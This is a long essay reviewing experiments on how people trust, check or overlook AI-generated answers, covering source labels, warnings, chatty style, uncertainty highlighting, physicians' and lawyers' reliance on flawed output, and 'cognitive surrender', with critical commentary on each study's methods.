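Colombatto and Fleming describe the effect as reduced for emotions, but overall they found no significant difference in how confident, trustworthy and competent participants rated the human and the algorithm.

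The order of the two agents affected the ratings. Participants who watched the algorithm first rated it 68.9 and then rated the person 73.2. Those who watched the person first rated the person 67.4 and then the algorithm 71.0. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing human mistakes made the algorithm look better by comparison, and some participants said the human choices had surprised them. A simpler possibility is that ratings drifted upward over time, which would produce the same numbers without any change in beliefs about humans or machines. In both groups the second agent got the higher rating, and ratings also rose during each block of trials.

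People may expect computers to be good at detecting patterns and recalling facts but not at recognising feelings, which would explain why the label mattered for stripes and populations but not for faces. The seventh experiment tested whether beliefs about ability can affect confidence ratings, using two algorithms and no human. The 57 participants first watched algorithms A and B find the stripes, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the second phase both were right 65% of the time, and participants no longer learned which choices were correct. They still rated the algorithm that had done better in the first phase as more confident (58.9 against 55.1).

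A belief about ability can therefore raise the confidence that people perceive in identical behaviour, but it may not explain the whole difference between humans and machines. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap in perceived confidence of under four points, less than half the gap between robot and person in the first experiment. But participants had watched only 44 choices by each algorithm, a weak influence compared with a lifetime of hearing what computers can do. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that people also have a general tendency to see machines as confident. They point out that people didn't rate humans as more confident than the algorithm on emotions, where they presumably expect humans to do better.

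Five of the seven experiments used the stripes. None used a chatbot, and the agents never wrote a sentence. A language model states its confidence in words, gives reasons and answers follow-up questions, and any of these could outweigh what people assume from the label. The experiments show that before an AI has told people anything, they expect it to be sure of itself and probably competent.

### Paying to check a paragraph

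In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2023) report an experiment on written text from the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Their registered plan was to recruit 450 people and show them paragraphs written by a human or by ChatGPT. They would tell 150 participants that the author was a human and another 150 that it was ChatGPT. The rest would get no label and would have to guess the author.

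Readers could trust a paragraph, reject it or buy a fact-check. They earned a bonus if they correctly judged whether the paragraph contained errors, and a smaller, guaranteed bonus if they bought the fact-check. Suppose the full bonus is $1 and the guaranteed one is 75 cents. A reader who cares only about the average payment should buy the check whenever she is less than 75% sure of her own verdict. Someone certain that a paragraph is false has as little reason to buy as someone certain that it is true, so purchases measure readers' doubt about their own judgement, which is not quite the same as their distrust of the author.

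Readers who saw a label were equally uncertain about human and AI text. They bought more fact-checks than readers who saw no label. *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), Buchanan's account of the published results, adds that they were also less confident in their ability to judge a paragraph's accuracy. This happened even when the label said that a human had written the text. Buchanan explains that people read differently when something prompts them at the outset to think about how a text was produced. In 2023, a label saying that a human had written a paragraph may also have suggested to readers that AI could have written it.

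Readers who had to guess the author behaved differently, trusting paragraphs more when they believed a human had written them. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign the guesses, so this difference may not reflect distrust of ChatGPT. A reader who noticed something wrong in a paragraph might have distrusted it first and attributed it to ChatGPT for that reason.

Buchanan sees the results as relevant to rules that would require disclosure of AI text, since a label made people more careful. But the experiment also labeled human text, which most disclosure rules wouldn't require, and putting a warning on only some texts can change how people see the rest. Antes and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which a "False" stamp on some headlines helped readers judge them, but also made unstamped headlines seem more accurate, including false ones. Labels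 on AI text might similarly make unlabeled text seem more credible.

### Choosing whom to ask

People's assumptions about a source can also affect where they look for an answer. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 short scenarios in which someone needs guidance, some factual and others about relationships between people. For each scenario, the students moved a slider between an AI such as ChatGPT and a human.

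They tended towards the AI for facts and towards the human for social matters. To find out how they arrived at these preferences, the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy walk towards one of two boundaries. One boundary stands for choosing the AI and the other for choosing the human. At each moment

New position = old position + v × length of the time step + random noise

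The drift rate v gives the direction and speed of the walk, with negative values leading towards the AI. The starting point z measures any bias before the walk begins, with 0.5 as neutral. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because boundaries that are farther apart take more evidence to reach.

Almost all of the difference was in the drift, which averaged −1.26 for factual scenarios and +0.70 for social ones. The starting point was 0.52 for both, and caution differed only modestly (2.94 for factual, 3.37 for social). Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students had little initial bias, and that the fast movement towards AI on factual questions may reflect reduced vigilance.

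The first conclusion holds only in a narrow sense. The starting point represents a student's preference before they take in the scenario, so a neutral value means that they had no general preference for AI or humans across topics. A fixed belief that computers are good with facts would take effect only once the student saw that the question was factual, so it would appear in the model as drift. The "evidence" in the model can't have been about the quality of an answer, because the students never saw one.

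For the same reason, the experiment can't show that participants were less vigilant. They had no false answer to catch, and it may be sensible to send a factual question to an AI and a personal one to a friend. The close match between drift rates and slider positions (an average correlation of 0.74) is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the model estimated drift partly from the choices the sliders recorded. The experiment does show a clear preference for the AI on factual questions, which disappears or reverses for matters of feeling, in agreement with Colombatto and Fleming's results.

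### Why the label helps in some studies and hurts in others

Much of the disagreement comes from what the AI is compared with. Colombatto and Fleming compared it with an anonymous participant, and people knew only that this participant had done the task before. In an experiment that PsyPost covered in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, the comparison was with a human nurse. People rated the credibility of health advice from 1 to 5, giving the human nurse an average of 3.53, an AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21. It is consistent to trust a computer more than a stranger but less than a nurse.

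In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, with advice from ChatGPT, fellow students or linguists. When the articles came from GPT-2, an early language model, the students relied more on both ChatGPT and the linguists than on their peers. Whether people rely more on AI or human advice may therefore depend on which humans give it.

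The task also matters because people expect different things from machines in different fields, and these expectations can be wrong. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) offered participants help with a similar detection task. Participants were willing to pay more for a ChatGPT-based detector than for collaboration with human peers, even though the detector was no more helpful and the humans did better on articles from the newer GPT-4o. They may well have assumed that an AI would be good at recognising AI-written text.

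Fu and Hanaki's participants paid a premium for AI, while Buchanan and Hickman's readers showed no preference between AI and human authors. Both experiments involved money, but Fu and Hanaki's participants were choosing a helper and had only their expectations to go on. Buchanan and Hickman's readers already had a paragraph to read and were deciding how far to trust their own judgment of it. Once people have content in front of them, they can judge that instead of the source. In the nurse experiment, some of the advice matched what most people would expect and some was accurate but surprising. According to PsyPost's full headline, this difference mattered more than who gave the advice.

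Some of the variation comes from how researchers present the sources. Colombatto and Fleming's participants watched both a human and a machine, which invites comparison, and the gap was widest when the machine came straight after the human. In Buchanan and Hickman's study, each reader who saw a label was told of only one kind of author. Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisors directly, but let people converse with them, so people could judge the advisor from experience as well as from the label.

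The meaning of the AI label also changes over time. Colombatto and Fleming registered their experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and Buchanan and Hickman collected their data in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was widely known for inventing references. People now associate "AI" with much more capable systems. If their response to the label depends on the ability they associate with it, as the experiment with algorithms A and B suggests, the size and perhaps the direction of these effects will change with AI's reputation, though the dependence on expectations should remain.

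### A conversational style and bad health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, Liao and Sundar told all 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, but made the assistant highly conversational for some and much less so for others. Each participant chose one question from a set of samples, and the assistant gave a false answer.

People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the claims were absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a report from Penn State University, gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A person can find such a claim slightly more credible and still reject it.

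Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational style makes this idea less likely to come to mind, which raises trust. The rule has little to do with whether a claim about ginger is true, but it made people generally reluctant to take advice from a machine, and that reluctance gave them some protection against bad advice. The conversational style seems to have removed it.

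Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, and it changed how credible people found false statements. This supports Maynard's hypothesis more directly than the evidence he relies on. But they had no human advisor for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether people respond as strongly to a chatty machine as to a chatty person.

The experiment also tested remedies. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to see whether evidence supported the assistant's answer before they could continue, a third could click the button if they wanted to, and a fourth had no way to verify the answer.

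The warning icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants who were offered the button clicked it, which is a respectable share for people with no personal stake in the answer. The rest didn't check false health advice even though checking took one click, which is quicker than in ordinary use.

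The people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust may have been partly a cause of the click. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it. In a real product, though, it would be a nuisance, and people who must run a check on every answer may soon stop reading the result.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. But most answers from current chatbots are true, and a good verification tool would have to maintain or raise trust in those. An experiment with only false answers can't test whether a tool does this. It also can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or only makes them more willing to accept answers, true or false.

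Politeness can make people less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found this in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, where they gave participants a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's etiquette. The result doesn't contradict Liao and Sundar's, which concerned chattiness rather than politeness, and a health assistant answering one question rather than a quiz. But it shows that predicting the effect of a chatbot's manner from how friendly it seems is risky.

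## Whether readers notice false answers

The AI label and a fluent style affect how much people trust an answer, but readers can also compare its claims with what they already know. This plausibility check should depend little on the answer's source.

### What noticing requires

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge. To notice the error, they have to know something relevant, such as that cooked rice spoils within days. They also have to think of it while reading, which usually happens without effort but may not if they are skimming. And the answer has to conflict with what they know clearly enough for them to see it, as two weeks does but eight days might not.

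To notice a false answer, a reader must have relevant knowledge, think of it, and see that it conflicts with the answer. Suppose she has relevant knowledge for half of the false answers she meets, thinks of it in 80% of those cases, and sees a clear conflict in 80% of those. She then notices 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%, of the false answers. Perfect attention, so that she always thought of what she knew, would raise this only to 40%. She would still miss the rest because she lacks the relevant knowledge or doesn't see a clear conflict.

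Readers often lack the knowledge to notice a false answer, because people mostly ask about things they don't know, and models seem to make more errors on obscure subjects. People who ask a model to summarise or draft something in their own field are better able to notice errors.

Readers who don't know an exact fact usually have a rough idea of what is possible, which helps them notice wild errors but not moderate ones. For example, a person who has never looked up the length of a car knows that it isn't forty metres.

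A reader who notices a problem may still do nothing about it. Someone can doubt the answer about rice, for example, but eat the rice without looking it up. In a literature review described by Analysis Group (2026), O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against other sources) and reliance (using it in a decision), which they say researchers often conflate.

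### Slightly false and grossly false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether people notice large falsehoods more often than small ones. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5, then a widely used ChatGPT model, write a true answer to each. They also got it to write a slightly false version and a grossly false one by presenting the task as a game. In one example, the colour given as white in the true answer became a "pale violet hue" in the slightly false version and neon green in the grossly false one, which added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

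The 419 American participants each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Answers | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning | Rated inaccurate, no warning | Rated inaccurate, with warning |
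|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

People rated true answers as more accurate than slightly false ones, and slightly false ones as more accurate than grossly false ones. Yet without a warning, they rated only a quarter of the slightly false answers and just under half of the grossly false ones as inaccurate. Nahar and colleagues point out that someone choosing ratings at random would have rated 40% of the false answers as inaccurate, since two of the five options counted as doing so.

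That comparison is a little harsh, because the middle option, "unsure", counted as a failure to detect the error. The average rating for slightly false answers was close to "unsure", so many participants who missed an error may have had doubts without being willing to call the answer wrong. Such doubt would be a kind of skepticism in O'Laughlin and colleagues' terms, and outside an experiment it might have led participants to look the answer up.

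When the researchers asked participants how they had recognised false answers, 71% mentioned claims that nobody could verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. People can spot many such flaws without knowing the subject. For example, almost anyone would find it odd that all the world's space agencies were keeping the same secret. A model's ordinary mistake is unlikely to include a conspiracy, so participants may have detected these false answers more often than they would detect ordinary mistakes.

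Nahar and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they already knew the answers, because asking would have made everyone more careful. Their results therefore can't distinguish people who lacked the relevant knowledge from people who had it and didn't use it.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) found that readers were less sensitive to how false a dialogue was. Each of 99 Polish university students rated the credibility of one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health. The accurate dialogue averaged 5.30 out of 7. A moderately pseudoscientific one, which said that exercise "detoxifies the brain", averaged 3.73. An extreme one, which said that electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign neural pathways, averaged 3.36. The difference between the two false dialogues was not statistically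 significant.

The researchers suggest that people judge such claims as either sound or unsound, with no degrees in between. But with only 33 readers per dialogue, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Each student saw only one dialogue and had nothing to compare it with, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants saw all three kinds of answer mixed together.

Rządeczka and colleagues focused on intellectual humility, the awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. Students who scored higher on a humility questionnaire gave lower credibility ratings to the moderately false dialogue (a correlation of −0.39) and the extreme one (−0.46), but not to the accurate one (−0.04). They conclude that humility makes people more skeptical of falsehoods without making them doubt everything.

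This would be good news for people who ask about things they don't know, but the evidence is weak. The conclusion depends on the correlations differing from one another, and with groups this small, a standard test of the differences gives p-values of roughly 0.15 and 0.07. Humble students may also have known more about health, since learning about a subject tends to show people how much there is to know.

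### What a general warning changes

The warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of true ones unchanged. The gap between true and slightly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between true and grossly false ones from 1.42 to 1.70. Participants therefore became somewhat better at telling true answers from false ones, rather than just more suspicious of all answers.

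A sentence that is the same under every answer can help people tell true from false, probably because it makes them read more carefully and so recall what they already know more often. Nahar and colleagues note that extra motivation helps only people with enough ability or prior knowledge, and they suspect that their fairly educated, computer-literate participants benefited more than the general public would.

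The improvement was small. Even with the warning, participants failed to mark 68% of the slightly false answers as inaccurate. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them.

In Liao and Sundar's experiment with a health assistant, a warning icon alone made no difference. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw a full-sentence warning 18 times, and two-thirds of the answers they rated were false, so they kept finding out that the warning was justified. Most of an ordinary chatbot's replies are true, so readers would have much less reason to keep paying attention to a warning under them.

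Research on news warnings has also produced mixed results. Nahar and colleagues cite Martel and Rand, who found that warning labels reduce belief in misinformation, and van der Meer and colleagues, who found that warnings reduce trust in authentic news too. Readers can't learn from a fixed notice which answer to doubt, so its effect depends on what they already know.

### An error that nobody caught

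Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied people who had to find answers for themselves. In spring 2023, they asked 90 online workers to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, with the rear seats folded down. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly but gave no sources.

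People using the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using ordinary search. On the first four pairs, where the model was usually right, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. It mixed up the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space figures for seats up and seats folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Of the people using ordinary search, 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

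None of the AI users who received wrong information seem to have noticed the error. Of the 51 people using the tool, 27 received wrong information, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The 47% who chose correctly were the other 24, who had all received accurate information. Nobody who got a wrong answer rephrased the question or asked again about one of the vehicles.

Most people who sent a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions into the tool, while those who sent one query and got a right answer tended to have put it in their own words. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies. One wording of the question happened to trigger the error, and people who didn't use that wording avoided the error by luck.

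This error was hard to spot. Few people know the cargo space of a 4Runner, and the wrong figure was a real measurement of the same car, so it was close enough to the true one to seem plausible. Participants rated the AI tool's results as reliable as the search engine's, even though the error had just led more than half of the tool's users to make a wrong choice.

The people using ordinary search looked up the measurements on web pages and mostly found the correct ones, so they didn't have to detect errors. Their higher accuracy reflects the quality of their sources more than their vigilance.

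### Marking doubtful figures

A program can try to show readers which figures to doubt. In a second experiment with 120 participants, Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3, an older model that let them see the probability it assigned to each piece of text. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red. A second group also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text.

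On the pair chosen to produce an error, 26% of participants who saw plain text picked the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy pairs was high in all three groups.

The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among participants whose first question compared both vehicles, 5 of 24 in the highlighted groups sent a meaningful follow-up query on the second pair, where the first reply was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third pair, where it was often wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair, although all 19 got a right answer for one pair and a wrong answer for the other.

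Highlighting pointed to a particular figure, which a general warning can't do, and it helped even people who knew nothing about cars. Still, more than 40% of participants in both highlighted groups chose the wrong vehicle, and checking was unusually effective in this experiment. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer, whereas a model in ordinary use may repeat its mistake.

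The method also works only if the model assigns low probabilities to its errors. The researchers arranged the third pair to meet this condition. If a model gave a wrong figure a 90% probability, the figure would be marked green, and a reader might trust it more than the same figure in plain text.

### Physicians and wrong advice

Professionals have much of the knowledge that online workers lack, so they ought to catch more errors. Several recent trials have tested this with physicians.

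*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

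Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about 28 points. The second group's first-choice diagnoses were right 76% of the time across all six cases, compared with 90% in the first group. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group still got about 62% of the flawed cases right. Training and medical knowledge therefore helped physicians resist many of the errors, though some of those correct diagnoses must have come from physicians who hadn't looked at the AI's advice.

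Physicians can also make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its suggestion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw the suggestions in some consultations, and in the rest the researchers recorded them without showing them to the doctors.

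When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion submitted a matching diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of the apparent overreliance was therefore agreement that would have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and misled both the doctors and the assistant. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but with so few doctors, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. Across all consultations, the assistant raised the share in which a doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62% to 75%. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

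Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own errors. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

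These specialists resisted about two-thirds of the bad advice and accepted about two-thirds of the good, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting all of its advice.

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. A source that seems to support the wrong answer may weaken the conflict between that answer and what the physician knows. These judgments could also partly reflect the decision, since physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

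The clearest figures on the effect of experience come from an experiment with a simulated AI that was not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

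The three groups were almost equally accurate when they weren't given wrong suggestions. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers' accuracy then fell by more than a third. Choosing a category for a mammogram is a matter of judgement, so a suggestion that is somewhat off may not clearly contradict what a radiologist sees.

Expertise does not fully protect against bad advice from people as well as from machines. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises a study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist.

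### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented failures to notice false answers are in the law. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

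Legal training doesn't help a lawyer spot an invented case from a model's description of it. No lawyer knows every case, and a model can supply a plausible name, court and date, and a ruling that supports the argument. A lawyer would probably notice if a model misstated a basic rule of contract law. But an unfamiliar decision that applies the rule correctly contradicts nothing she knows, so she would have to look it up to discover that it doesn't exist.

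Arbitrators, prosecutors and judges also have difficulty noticing false answers. In one of the spring 2026 cases in Charlotin's database, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In another, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order, and the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the parties using AI.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks notes. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases in the American part of the database in October 2025, and analysed another 114 that involved lawyers. Of the law firms in those 114 cases, 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. We can't tell from these counts whether people with less training or support are worse at catching errors, because small practices dominate the American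 legal profession and nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI, which we would need to calculate error rates.

People who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems with built-in document search hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

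The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. If he is right, the decline reflects fewer errors rather than more careful readers. The database leaves out every invented case that no court noticed. A real case that a model misdescribed is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it.

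Scientists miss invented references as well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction. The invented references disproportionately credited prominent scholars. This may make them harder to spot, because a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar title under a famous name can easily assume it is a paper she hasn't read.

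## When people think for themselves and when they take the answer

Most of the lawyers who filed invented cases could have discovered the problem by searching for the cases. But looking something up takes effort, and so does reading slowly enough to notice a contradiction. So before people check an answer, they first decide whether to judge it at all or simply accept it. They seldom make this decision consciously, but experimenters can vary the factors that should influence it and see how people respond.

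### What makes a check worthwhile

A reader could in principle compare the effort of checking an answer with what the check is likely to save her:

Value of a check = chance that the answer is wrong × chance of correcting it × cost of the error

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, she would correct half of the errors she looked for, and an error would cost her $20. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $20, or $1, and she may reasonably skip it if it takes ten minutes. If the error would cost $2,000, the same check is worth $100. (This leaves out the risk that she replaces a right answer with a wrong one.)

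Someone deciding whether to check an answer doesn't know how likely it is to be wrong or how likely she is to correct an error, so she has to rely on her beliefs about both. Confidence in the source makes an error seem less likely, and confidence in herself makes her expect to correct it. If either belief is mistaken, she can weigh everything sensibly and still skip a check she should have made.

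*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

People tend to rely too much on themselves when they get advice from other people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's opinion, even though moving halfway would be more accurate. Koriat and Goldsmith found that people answering from memory withhold more answers when the penalty for errors is higher.

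### Asking for a plan

In the first of the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 Americans could request a ready-made AI plan for each of four events, and they did so 81% of the time. They asked more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in their own planning. More than half of the plans they wrote after asking were over 80% similar to the AI's.

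The researchers removed one step from each of the AI's plans. People who declined the AI's advice included that step in 30% of their own plans, compared with 15% for people who asked for the advice. Since people who decline help may be better planners, the researchers ran a second experiment with 300 participants, in which they randomly chose who received advice and removed three steps from each AI plan. People working alone included 25% of the missing steps, compared with 18% for people with advice, so the advice caused some people to leave out steps they would otherwise have thought of. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing in the text conflicts with what the reader knows.

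Even so, the advice made the plans better overall. Plans made with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for plans people made alone.

Receiving advice also raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it raised people's self-confidence too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. The estimates imply that advice raised self-confidence for people who started with little and lowered it for people who started with a lot.

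### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. A wrong answer to such a puzzle often takes only seconds to check, so these experiments test willingness to think more than knowledge.

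In Study 1, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% excludes trials in which people didn't open the chat. Across all trials with a faulty assistant, people followed its wrong answers about 42% of the time.

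Many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have given one anyway, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A faulty assistant lowered overall accuracy by about 14 points. If it affected only people who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, and roughly two-thirds of those who followed a wrong answer would have missed the puzzle without the assistant. The Spanish family doctors also often made the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its answer.

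Access to the assistant helped slightly on average. If it had been right on half the trials and wrong on the other half, people would have got about 51% right, compared with 46% without it. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, from 65% to 77%. People weren't told which answers were wrong, and confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had received more faulty ones.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

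In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on puzzles without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI more, but it had little effect. People under pressure consulted the chat on 50% of the trials where it was available, compared with 54% for those with no time limit, and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75%.

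Time pressure made it harder for people to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When they consulted a faulty assistant, the share of trials in which they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%, under the 30-second limit. This may be partly because reading the chat used up some of that time, and the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

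In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed accurate answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

They had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The percentages imply that discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the threshold for accepting an answer barely moved (c rose from about −1.0 to −0.8). One likely reason is that they worked harder at solving the puzzles themselves, since payment and feedback also raised accuracy on a puzzle without the AI from 42% to 64%.

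The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since participants got both or neither. Participants also can't have learned much about the assistant from the feedback, because someone who opened the chat for three of the six puzzles where it was available would have seen only one or two wrong answers.

Study 3 also measured confidence after each puzzle. Confidence averaged 82% when the AI was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and was no lower after faulty answers than after accurate ones. People were still more likely to be right when they were more confident.

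### What "cognitive surrender" claims

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a "System 3". They argue that it now influences decisions as much as the other two, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work.

Shaw and Nave also distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. When people consulted an assistant that gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classified each trial by its outcome. They counted it as surrender if the person followed the wrong answer (73.2% of these trials) and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle (19.7%). In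 the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one.

This classification is based on what people answered, so it doesn't measure how much they thought. Someone who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, reaches the wrong answer of 10 cents and then sees that the AI agrees is counted as having surrendered, while someone who copies a right answer without thinking isn't counted. The large gap in accuracy between accurate and faulty trials doesn't measure scrutiny either, because any advice that influences people will produce a gap, however carefully they consider it.

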